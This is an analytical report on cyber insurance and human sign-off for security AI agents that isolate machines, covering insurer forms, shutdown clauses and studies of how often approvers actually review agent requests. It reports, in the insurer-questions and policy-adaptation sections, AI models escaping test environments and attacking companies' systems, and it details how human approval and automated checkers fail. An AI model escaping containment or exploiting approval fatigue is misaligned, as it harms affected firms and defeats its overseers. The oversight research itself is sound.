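Sophos' *Optimize Your Cyber Insurance Position* reports that organisations with an MDR service claim $75,000 on average, against $3 million for those that rely on endpoint protection alone, a difference of 97.5%. Sophos sells MDR and uses the figure to promote it. The organisations also chose their own protection, and a firm that pays for round-the-clock monitoring probably has better backups and patches its systems sooner. Either would reduce its claims even if the monitoring achieved nothing. A few very large losses can also distort an average.

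Even if MDR caused the whole difference, the figure wouldn't show whether requiring approval is harmful, because it groups MDR users whose provider acts alone with those whose provider has to ask first. Comparing Sophos' own customers in Authorize and Collaborate modes would be much more informative, if the firms were otherwise similar.

*The AI Insurance Application Playbook* (Sneider, 2026) gives a more modest figure for EDR, which it attributes to the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. Each 25% increase in EDR deployment went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If the steps are percentage points and the effect compounds, a firm that went from no deployment to full deployment would be about 34% less likely to have a breach (1 − 0.9⁴). This is a second-hand report of a correlation, which may arise because careful firms install more EDR. The figure also concerns how many machines have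 the software, not whether the software can isolate them without human approval.

Some insurers sell response services themselves. At-Bay asks applicants about MDR and offers its own on its *Cyber* web page. Coalition sells an automated service called Wirespeed, which its *Policyholder Guidance for Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* advertises as going "beyond MDR". In June 2026 Coalition argued on its blog that automation "bridges the gap left by human-led protection". An insurer has a better reason than most vendors to be right about this, since it pays for the losses if the product fails. But it also earns money from the product, and a blog post is weaker evidence than claims data comparing automatic response with response after approval.

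### Questions about AI agents

The published forms give little sign that insurers now question applicants closely about AI agents, though many articles from 2025 and 2026 report that they do. Most of the discussion concerns agents that run business processes rather than agents that defend the network.

Philadelphia Indemnity asks applicants on its application form to estimate the share of their revenue that comes from AI software or services, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. The question is about what the applicant sells, so a bank that uses an AI agent to isolate infected laptops could answer "none".

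Other material is advice or commentary. IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025) discusses agents that make pricing, transaction or operational decisions, where one error can spread quickly. Its suggested controls begin with human-in-the-loop oversight and include identity and access management and model monitoring. A Chubb flyer encourages brokers to discuss what level of board oversight and what evidence of governance insurers expect, but it doesn't specify either. In Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, an analyst at the risk-modelling firm CyberCube describes a shift from AI "copilots" to autonomous agents.

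Phil Dawson of the insurer Armilla seems sceptical that human approval can remain the main safeguard. He told TPI Media Group that the purpose of advanced AI is to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". An insurer that takes this view would presumably care more about how often an agent is wrong than about who signs off its actions. Dawson, too, was talking about agents that businesses use to increase revenue.

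The more specific claims are harder to verify, because no form or insurer's statement has surfaced to confirm them. *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Cyber Insurance* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, describes renewal calls in August 2026 where clients had to explain how autonomous their AI was, what data it could reach without a human in the loop and who was watching it. The post links these questions to an incident in July, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The website State of AI names five insurers, including AIG, that supposedly added AI sections to their 2026 renewals.

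Sneider's playbook, on the same website, lists 20 AI questions but says that no single insurer asks all of them. At-Bay's June 2026 forms still consist largely of tick boxes above an officer's signature, although the playbook says that "self-attestation is dead" and that insurers now demand screenshots, logs and proof of tested controls. At-Bay's forms, including one specifically for technology companies, have no questions about AI agents. Neither does Tokio Marine HCC's January 2026 form, though its glossary mentions artificial intelligence as a feature of modern antivirus software.

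Older questions may already cover security agents without naming them. An agent that disables accounts across a company may need a highly privileged service account, which is an account used by software instead of a person. AIG asks applicants to list every privileged service account, with its privileges, the software it supports, the machines it logs in to and why it needs that access. Beazley asks how many service accounts have full administrator rights and whether unusual behaviour by one triggers an alert. AXIS asks whether the applicant logs and monitors everything such accounts do.

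These questions, all from 2022 and 2023, cover an agent's identity, privileges and logging reasonably well, but not human approval. AIG's question about approving high-level access applies to people's administrator accounts and expressly excludes service accounts. The bank might therefore have to disclose that its agent can disable any account in the company, but not whether anyone has to approve this first.

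### Checks after the sale

During the policy, insurers mostly follow a client's security by observing it from outside or relying on what the client reports. Travelers added always-on threat monitoring and tailored alerts to all its cyber policies in 2025 (Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages*, 2025). At-Bay includes its own security platform with each policy and requires clients to name an employee who can receive its warnings. Corvus offers up to 25% off the retention to clients who complete a security questionnaire before discovering an incident (Corvus' *Stay a step ahead*).

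These are insurers' descriptions of their own services, so they don't show how often anyone tests a client's answers. Outside monitoring or another questionnaire wouldn't show whether the bank's agent could isolate a server at 02:14. An insurer could find out by asking for the results of a containment drill. It could also examine the settings after a claim, but by then the bank could no longer correct its answer.

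Tokio Marine HCC requires applicants to promise that MFA will stay in force throughout the policy, but does not ask for the same promise about automatic containment. Applicants only have to report changes they learn of before cover begins. At-Bay's *Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (2025) asks about changes to earlier answers on security controls, including any the client expects in the next 12 months.

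Containment settings can easily change during a policy. Suppose a bank truthfully tells its insurer in January that its EDR software contains threats automatically on every machine. In May the software isolates a healthy payments server, customers complain, and the security team adds an approval step for servers that afternoon. Nobody on the team has seen the insurance form, and the officer who signed it doesn't know about the change. If the policy requires the bank to report the change, the bank is already in breach. Otherwise, the January answer could still be on file at renewal, when an officer who asks only whether the bank still has the same EDR product will confirm that nothing has changed.

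## Will insurance pay when a firm's own containment stops the business?

Cyber insurance can pay for income that a firm loses by cutting off its own systems, if there was a real intruder and the outage lasted long enough. If the software isolated a healthy server by mistake, payment depends on small differences in policy wording, and the firm may get nothing. None of the three shutdown clauses compared below requires an employee to approve the action, but one requires the insurer's prior consent, which an automated agent acting within seconds has no time to obtain.

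A log entry showing that a person approved the isolation can still affect the claim. If the alarm was false, the entry could help the bank under one insurer's policy wording and hurt it under another's.

### What interruption cover pays for

Business-interruption cover replaces income that a firm loses while its systems are down. Insurers usually count the net profit the firm would have earned, plus the wages and other running costs it still has to pay. Business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

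The cover leaves out some of the costs of an outage. Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance*, which explains extracts from the insurer's policy, excludes sales that are "delayed but not lost". If the bank's customers send their payments a day later and the bank earns the same fees, the delay doesn't count as lost income. Another part of the policy would have to cover any compensation the bank owes its customers.

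The outage must also have a cause that the policy lists, called a trigger. There are three main ones:

- a security breach, such as an intruder using the system without permission
- a system failure, which is an outage without an attacker
- a deliberate shutdown to limit an attack, known as voluntary shutdown cover

Insurers offer the third because containment does not clearly fit under the other two. The bank, not the intruder, cut off the server, and a system failure is usually unintended. The bank could argue that the intruder caused the outage by making the isolation necessary, but it would have to persuade the insurer.

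Voluntary shutdown cover isn't always standard. AXA XL lists it as available by endorsement, an addition to the basic policy. The *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement* (2026) from PLF, Oregon's insurance fund for lawyers, covers lost income only when a security breach caused the interruption.

### Three shutdown clauses compared

Corvus's form for technology companies covers the "reasonable and necessary intentional shutdown" of a system that the policyholder operates. The firm must have acted to mitigate or avoid a loss that would otherwise have resulted directly from a security breach, a privacy breach or extortion. A 2021 form from the US insurer AmTrust and a specimen policy from Coalition (2022) have similar clauses. An EU bank would probably buy a different wording, but it should check whether that wording covers intentional shutdown and on what conditions.

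| | Corvus | AmTrust | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clause covers | An intentional shutdown | A voluntary and intentional shutdown or interruption | A disruption or voluntary shutdown |
| Limit | Reasonable and necessary | Only as far as necessary to limit the loss | Must aim to mitigate a loss the policy covers |
| Who must decide | The clause names nobody | "The Company" | "You", which includes employees |
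| Insurer's consent | The clause doesn't require it | Shutdowns are not on the list of things that need consent | Required beforehand |
| Could an automatic isolation qualify? | Probably, if the firm set it up on purpose | Probably, on the same basis | Only if the insurer agreed in advance |

An isolated server keeps running without a network, so it is not quite shut down. AmTrust and Coalition avoid this problem by also covering an "interruption" or "disruption". Under Corvus' clause, the bank would have to argue that a payments server nobody can reach is effectively shut down. That argument seems reasonable.

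The word "intentional" is harder to apply to an automatic action. The intention has to be the bank's, and the bank can argue that it formed one when it approved the rule letting the agent isolate servers. A record of that approval, with its date, scope and reasons, would therefore be valuable in a claim. An insurer could object that the bank chose the tool but never decided to shut down that particular server. This would be an odd objection when insurers ask applicants whether they use automated containment, but the policy wording doesn't rule it out.

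If isolating one server would have been enough and the agent cut off 40, AmTrust could refuse to pay for the losses from isolating the other 39. To show that the isolation was necessary, the bank needs the evidence that was available at 02:14. The analyst's approval adds to that evidence only if it includes reasons.

Coalition's consent requirement is the hardest for an agent to meet. This clause requires only "prior consent", while the policy elsewhere requires "prior written consent", so a phone call might be enough. But an analyst with five minutes to decide is unlikely to call the insurer, and an agent acting alone won't. The bank should ask the insurer to agree in advance, in writing, to any containment under the bank's response plan. Coalition sells an automated response service itself, so refusing would be awkward.

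Without consent, the bank could instead claim under the security-breach trigger by arguing that the intruder caused the outage. The insurer would have a good counterargument, because the consent requirement would have almost no purpose if that trigger already covered every shutdown after an intrusion.

The forms also differ on shutdowns that an authority orders. AmTrust covers a shutdown that a regulator expressly requires because of a cyber event, while Coalition excludes losses from any court order or demand requiring a shutdown. If the bank isolated its server at 02:14 and its supervisor told it at 09:00 to stay offline, the bank would need a record of when the shutdown changed from its own decision to the supervisor's order.

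### The waiting period and the bank's €700,000

Interruption cover has a waiting period, the number of hours that must pass before the insurer owes anything. Coalition's specimen policy sets it at eight hours. For a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic, the wait drops to one hour if the firm uses a protection provider from the insurer's list.

Suppose the bank isolates its payments server at 02:14 because of a real intruder and restores it 14 hours later. It loses €50,000 an hour, or €700,000 in total. Corvus pays only for losses after the waiting period. If that period is eight hours, the insurer would cover the remaining six, or €300,000, less the retention. The bank would bear the retention and the other €400,000.

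Some policies treat the waiting period only as a threshold. Coalition requires an interruption longer than the waiting period but counts the loss from the start of the interruption, so the bank could claim the full €700,000, less the retention. Coalition's *What is Direct and Contingent Business Interruption coverage* also describes cover as limited to incidents that exceed the waiting period. AmTrust's definitions also suggest that the waiting period is a threshold.

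| Length of outage | Total loss | Paid if the first 8 hours don't count | Paid if 8 hours is a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | €350,000 | €0 | €0 |
| 9 hours | €450,000 | €50,000 | €450,000 |
| 14 hours | €700,000 | €300,000 | €700,000 |

In practice the loss won't be the same every hour. If the bank loses €20,000 an hour for the first six hours, while most customers are asleep, and €72,500 an hour for the next eight, the total is still €700,000. The waiting period then removes only €265,000, and the insurer covers €435,000.

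Under both versions, the firm pays for short outages, so insurance does little to cover mistakes that a well-run team catches quickly. If the agent isolates the wrong server at 02:14 and the analyst releases it at 07:00, the bank has no claim, however the policy defines a system failure.

Requiring approval to reconnect a server can also reduce a claim. Coalition stops counting when the interruption ends or when it could have ended if the firm had acted with "due diligence and dispatch". Suppose engineers confirm at 12:14 that the server is clean, but a manager doesn't approve its release until 16:14. The insurer could stop the count after ten hours, which would cut a €700,000 claim to €500,000. Firms should therefore settle who may reconnect a server as well as who may isolate it.

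### If there was no intruder

Suppose the same outage happens because the agent mistook an administrator's maintenance for an attack. The bank still loses €700,000. After the loss from the first eight hours is deducted, the claim is worth either €300,000 or nothing.

Voluntary shutdown cover will probably not help. Corvus' clause covers loss that a breach would otherwise have caused, and here there was no breach. The bank has a slightly better argument under AmTrust's policy, which defines a privacy breach to include a "suspected" one. But the policy covers a shutdown only as far as necessary to limit a loss the company would otherwise incur, and there was no such loss because there was no intruder.

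The bank would then have to claim for a system failure, and here the approval record could matter a great deal.

| Wording | What counts as a system failure | Effect of the analyst's logged approval |
|---|---|---|
| Corvus | Listed causes, including an error by an employee or senior executive | May help, because it identifies a person who made an error |
| AmTrust and Beazley | An "unintentional and unplanned" interruption | May hurt, because it shows that someone intended the isolation |
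| Coalition | An "unintentional, unplanned, or unexpected" one, but not a design failure in third-party software | Probably small, though it may help to show that a person's decision was the cause |

Corvus defines an employee as a natural person. If the agent isolated the server on its own, the bank would have to find a human mistake that led to it, such as an engineer setting the confidence threshold too low. If the analyst approved the isolation at 02:18, the bank can already identify from the log a person who made a mistake. This wording could benefit a bank whose analyst signed off without reviewing the decision.

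Under the AmTrust and Beazley wording, the same log entry is a problem for the bank because it shows that the analyst meant to isolate the server. If the agent acted alone, it isn't obvious which side would win. The bank could argue that nobody intended to cut off a healthy machine, and the insurer could answer that the software did what the bank had configured it to do.

Zurich's *Cyber Solution Policy*, a UK form, is broader on this point. If the policyholder has bought the relevant section, the policy covers interruptions caused by an "administrative error", including a negligent act by the policyholder or a service provider while operating the computer systems. That could plausibly include an MDR firm wrongly isolating the bank's server.

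Other policies may not cover income lost because of a false alarm. Chubb (2019) covers an interruption only if a malicious computer act caused it. The same form pays response expenses for a "reasonably suspected" security failure, so after a false alarm the bank might recover the cost of the investigation, but none of the income it lost in the meantime. PLF's wording would also exclude the lost income.

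The burden of proof can fall on the policyholder. Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy* (2026) distinguishes malicious from operational system failures, and pays only if the firm gives "clear evidence" that its loss resulted directly from the event it claims for. An approval with a name and a time can't show whether there was an intruder, so the firm needs the original alerts, the agent's findings, the login records and the conclusions of whoever investigated afterwards.

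### The precedent of the call-back

Insurers already make cover for one common payment fraud depend on a check by the policyholder. In this fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier and emails new bank details. AmTrust, Beazley and PLF exclude the resulting loss unless the firm first authenticated the instruction by a method other than the one used to send it. In practice, a clerk has to call the supplier on a number already on file.

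These clauses require the check itself and don't mention paperwork. A firm that can't document the call may still struggle to prove it happened. Tokio Marine HCC's condition for invoice fraud is milder. The firm must have used commercially reasonable verification procedures before paying, or show that it would have done so if not for the criminal's alteration.

Insurers also ask, when they sell the policy, whether the customer confirms new or changed payment details by an alternative method, though a "No" doesn't necessarily prevent a sale. Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025) records that answer.

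At least one policy goes further: Zurich pays extortion costs only if one of the policyholder's directors consents to the payment. Insurers can evidently make human approval a condition of cover, but none of the interruption or shutdown clauses above does so for containment, whether by an agent or by older software.

If insurers do add a sign-off condition for containment, the call-back would be a better model than the director's consent, because the clerk who rings the supplier gets information that didn't come from the fraudster. A comparable condition would require the analyst to check a source that the agent did not write, and would apply only where the bank could tolerate the delay.

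### How insurers are adapting policies to AI agents

Reuters reported in August 2026 that MSIG, QBE, Beazley and other insurers were reviewing their cyber policies because of AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies' systems. According to Claims Journal's version of the report, insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions.

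Insurers' statements were fairly reassuring about attacks. Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, said that losses still fall under a cyber policy if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said that companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it was developing new cover. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA expected that insurers would have to keep reviewing their policy language.

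A defensive agent's false alarm is a different problem, because no conventional cyber incident has occurred. The agent had valid access, stayed within its permissions and worked as designed. Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions described targeted exclusions that parts of the industry are discussing, though her account does not show that any are in force. Some would apply when a single AI model causes losses at many firms at once, and others when an agent working as designed makes a costly autonomous decision, which some insurers may class as a non-cyber event.

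The law firm Morgan Lewis draws a similar distinction in *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker*, which suggests that a poor decision within an agent's authority may look more like an operational or professional-liability loss. That would not help the bank much, since liability insurance generally covers other people's claims against the policyholder, not the policyholder's own lost income.

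If insurers did exclude autonomous decisions, human approval would become more valuable, because the bank could say that the analyst had made the decision. A carelessly drafted exclusion would encourage firms to put a person's name on every action, regardless of what that person had read. The bank would do better to negotiate a shutdown clause that expressly includes pre-authorised automatic containment and applies when the bank reasonably suspected an attack, even if the suspicion proved wrong.

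In the meantime, Morgan Lewis advises firms to preserve logs of an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals. The bank's permission logs would show what the bank had authorised in advance, and its decision logs would show why the agent acted.

### Reasons to write less down

Litigation, by contrast, discourages candid records. Customers who lost money during the outage may sue, and a note in which the analyst admits approving the isolation without opening the evidence would help their case. Legal privilege lets a client withhold certain confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent in court. The rules differ between countries, but they give a firm a reason to discuss its mistakes through lawyers and to keep candid assessments out of ordinary incident tickets.

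Cyber policies often bring lawyers in early. Chubb's form includes a law firm in the response team as the "Cyber Incident Response Coach", whose role includes giving legal advice before any lawsuit. Coalition offers a two-hour consultation with a lawyer as part of its initial response service. It also agrees in advance to certain legal and forensic fees if the policyholder chooses firms from its list. Early legal advice helps a firm under attack because it may have notification duties within hours. It also gives lawyers an opportunity to influence what the firm writes down, though the policy terms don't show how often lawyers advise writing less.

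Privilege generally protects communications, not the underlying facts. The bank can't make the isolation log confidential by sending it to a lawyer, and DORA requires it to keep such records. It is easier to withhold, or never write, the analyst's explanation of which evidence they opened, what they doubted and why they went ahead. A cautious firm could therefore have a complete record of its sign-offs that shows very little about how analysts reviewed the decisions.

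That caution can cost money in an insurance claim. AmTrust requires policyholders to provide the information and cooperation it reasonably asks for, and Tokio Marine HCC wants clear evidence of the cause. If the only account of why the bank isolated the server is in a confidential report to its lawyers, the bank may have to either disclose the report, which can put the privilege at risk, or accept a weaker claim.

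The bank can avoid much of this conflict by recording the facts separately from any inquiry into blame. At 02:18 the analyst can note that the calendar showed no maintenance and that the administrator's login came from an unfamiliar device. Both facts support the insurance claim and would help defend a lawsuit. The later inquiry into whether the analyst should have noticed something else can go through the lawyers.

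## Do the people who approve agents' actions review them?

People who approve agents' actions sometimes review them, but a firm has little reason to assume that they do. In the best experiment with professional analysts, about half of those using an AI agent accepted a false alarm from it, though analysts working without it made nearly as many mistakes. Users of coding agents see many more approval requests, grant almost all of them and seldom notice a dangerous one. No published study appears to have measured how analysts handle requests to isolate a machine or disable an account, so this evidence comes from related tasks.

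### When an analyst's assistant is wrong

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial with 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Fifty-two analysts worked without AI, while 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and could open a short justification for it. A third group received the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that an agent was involved.

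The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Microsoft planted two for each analyst. One verdict called a malicious email harmless and the other called a harmless email malicious, both with plausible justifications. Analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" ones were correct. Their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy.

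| Planted mistake | Analysts who got it wrong with the agent | Analysts who got it wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email, agent's verdict "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious email, agent's verdict "harmless" | 46% | 17% |

A false all-clear made analysts much more likely to miss an attack. A false alarm had no clear effect, and Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. They also spent longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each against 1.9 for the group without AI. (The paper's table labels these times as seconds, but they add up to its totals only as minutes.)

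The conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. Each analyst saw one false alarm, and a rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% range from 13 percentage points fewer errors with the agent to 25 points more. Microsoft also sells the product.

A request to isolate a server most resembles the "malicious" verdict, because the agent reports an attack and the analyst must agree or disagree. If the bank's analysts performed as the trial's did, they would approve about half of the agent's mistaken requests, even after examining the evidence. When the agent misses an attack, it sends no request, so the approval step gives the analyst no chance to correct the false all-clear.

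Other studies of security teams provide less evidence about mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested analysts on simulated cases with and without Dropzone AI, a commercial investigation tool. Those who had the tool finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. These are averages, so they don't show how analysts did when the tool was wrong. In interviews with 25 practitioners, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that over-reliance on language models was a central concern, but interviews can't show how common over-reliance is.

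*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) reports the closest published figure to an approval rate for containment. When customers confirmed or dismissed a Copilot recommendation, they confirmed it 89% of the time. The recommendations include containing an account, isolating a device and stopping a virtual machine, but the figure also covers advice on classifying and investigating incidents.

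### A university team at work

The most encouraging evidence comes from real alerts at a large US university. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built a language-model "companion" that investigated an alert and drafted the analyst's report. It could look up data but not change any system. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026.

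The analysts kept at least some of the companion's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%. On the 34 tickets where they didn't keep the recommendation, they deleted the action it proposed. In 10 of the 30 cases the companion called malicious, the analysts filed a report recommending no action. In two of these, someone had already disabled the user or the firewall had already dropped the traffic, so at least some of the companion's recommendations concerned containment. In the other eight, the analysts also changed the verdict to a less serious one.

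These analysts were clearly making their own decisions. They often kept the whole investigation but cut the recommendation at the end. Comparing only the wording would not have revealed this, because the median similarity between the drafts and final reports was 96.7%.

The study can't show how many mistakes the analysts missed, because nobody independently rechecked the tickets. The analysts chose when to use the companion, and their employer had not officially approved it, so they had reason to be cautious. On 26 tickets they removed the companion's expressions of uncertainty, which made the final record sound more confident than the draft. Near the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A follow-up a year later could show whether the same people still deleted a third of its recommendations.

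### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents provide much more data on approvals. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer for approval before acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

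Anthropic also tested whether people read permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

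Anthropic was arguing for that checker, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. The result is still hard to dismiss, because more than 85% of the testers approved the dangerous command displayed in the prompt.

Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approving each step. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of an Anthropic report, finds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving actions beforehand to watching the work and stepping in, though an interruption may just mean that the user has changed their mind.

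Smaller studies suggest why people stop reading. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of the 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts.

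People can do better when requests are few and plainly worded. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

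Another group in Yan's experiment could write rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They saw fewer prompts than the group that decided on each action individually, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. The prompts in the rule-writing group depended on each person's rules, which limits the comparison. The result still counts against the idea that people automatically read more carefully when they have fewer requests to answer.

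The habit of approving without reading could easily carry over to a security team, because the requests can also be frequent, similar and usually correct. The percentages probably won't carry over, because developers approve commands to get on with their own work, whereas judging alerts is an analyst's job, and isolating a payments server is more conspicuous than running another command. But a mistaken isolation request may be harder to spot than the commands in Anthropic's test, because it can look exactly like a correct one. An unsure analyst may also approve because refusing a correct isolation leaves an intruder on the network, whereas a developer who refuses a harmless command loses only a little time.

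### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate doesn't show that approvers are careless, because most of a good agent's requests should be approved. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 containment actions, of which 970 are right. An approver who studies every case and always decides correctly would approve 97% of them, the same rate as an approver who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random.

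| | Careful approver | Approver who reads nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions approved | 970 | 941 |
| Wrong actions approved | 0 | 29 |
| Right actions refused | 0 | 29 |
| Wrong actions refused | 30 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The second approver cuts off 29 healthy machines and leaves 29 real threats alone, but has the same approval rate as the first.

The approval rate is informative only if the firm knows from another source how often the agent is right. The model simulated in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* was wrong in two of its 16 daily actions, so a careful approver would approve about 87.5% of its requests. If the bank's analysts approved 97%, they would be letting through at least 95 mistakes in every 1,000 requests.

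The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's 97%, since most of the prompts were probably for routine commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read some requests. But users may reject a safe plan because they want something else, so plans and commands are not directly comparable. The planted command is much stronger evidence than either percentage because Anthropic knew the right answer.

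### What the approver sees

Approvers can't review an action's effects if the request doesn't show them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. In 80 of the reports, users had turned off the prompts.

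More information can help approvers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

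| What the prompt included | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

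Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last gain, from the log to the organised version, could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they also refused a few more safe ones.

A comparable prompt for containment would show the analyst which payments would stop and link each claim about the intruder to the original alert. In the experiment, a separate recorder supplied the facts without relying on the agent's account, but the bank's analyst may have only the agent's summary.

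Explanations from the AI have a mixed record. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye-tracking showed that people looked at the explanations and spent less time on the shift plan. The explanations did not change how much of the AI's advice they accepted, and the study concludes that the explanations worked as reassurance. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues had 58 people who were not professional analysts look for phishing emails or network intrusions with a language model's help. The model improved their results overall, but they accepted its confident answers more readily, whether those answers were right or wrong.

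The form of an explanation may affect how accurately people judge alerts. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants were fastest with a short written rationale, but they classified only 71% of alerts correctly, and novices sometimes accepted the text uncritically. Accuracy was 78% when the display explained what would have changed the AI's answer, for example if the address had not been on a threat list, and 82% when it combined a confidence bar with an optional rationale. The study was small, used simulated alerts and had no group without explanations. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, cite earlier work in which analysts made little use of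 a deployed explainable-AI tool and became no more accurate.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated checker so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The checker sees only the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take. It did worse in tests when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions. It is odd, then, for a firm to show its human approver text that Anthropic considers too persuasive for its checker, although people differ from language models and may need the explanation to understand a complicated alert.

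The university's companion is a better example to follow. Analysts hardly used it when it reported its findings only as text. Use rose sharply after the researchers added screenshots of the pages where it had found each fact. The companion's language model couldn't produce images, so a screenshot showed that the finding was real. Banstola and colleagues attribute the increase to analysts being able to check a claim without repeating the search.

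The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. Google's rule that anyone who declines an action must give a reason could similarly discourage people from declining mistaken actions if approving takes only a click.

### Four minutes for each proposal

Suppose the bank's agent asks for approval of everything it does and makes 120 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If the analyst takes no breaks and does no other work, that leaves four minutes for each proposal. If approvals can take up only half the shift, the analyst has two minutes per proposal.

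The studies give an idea of what people can do in that time.

| Decision | Time for one | Time for 120 |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant's everyday action (Yan) | 8 seconds | 16 minutes |
| An agent's request with its consequence shown (Hossain and colleagues) | 33 seconds | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| A malicious email, with an agent's help (Bono) | 2.8 minutes | 5 hours 36 minutes |
| A security ticket, with an agent's help (Banstola and colleagues) | 7.6 to 20.6 minutes | 15 to 41 hours |

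The last row gives the medians for the three analysts who used the companion most. These times overstate the work of judging a case because they include interruptions and filing a report. But even if the fastest analyst spent only half of the median 7.6 minutes judging the case, 120 cases would fill almost the whole shift. An analyst who clears all 120 and still does other work probably gives most of them much less attention than the university's analysts gave each ticket.

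The analyst's attention may also fade. In Anthropic's test, testers who had answered 50 prompts caught about one dangerous command in 20. At 15 proposals an hour, the analyst would reach the fiftieth after three hours and 20 minutes. The testers were answering prompts during a coding task, so an analyst's attention may fade at a different rate.

Containment alone should produce far fewer requests. The simulated model took 16 containment actions a day, which would leave an analyst about 90 minutes for each if they arrived evenly. But an attack that spreads produces many requests at once, so the analyst could have too little time to review the most important decisions even if the average workload is low. If the agent finds signs of the intruder on 20 machines and the analyst has five minutes to answer, that leaves 15 seconds per machine.

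Extra time doesn't guarantee a good review either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents' coding work ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An analyst could likewise spend all four minutes rereading alerts and never open the maintenance calendar.

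### When approvers refuse

The university study contains the best-documented cases of analysts stopping an AI's mistake. In one, a Windows computer had contacted a website that reports a visitor's internet address. Some malware does this, and the alert linked to a known malware sample as background. The companion reported the sample as though it were on the computer, even though it had found no matching activity there. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. If an agent with the power to isolate machines had made that mistake unchecked, it could have cut off a healthy computer.

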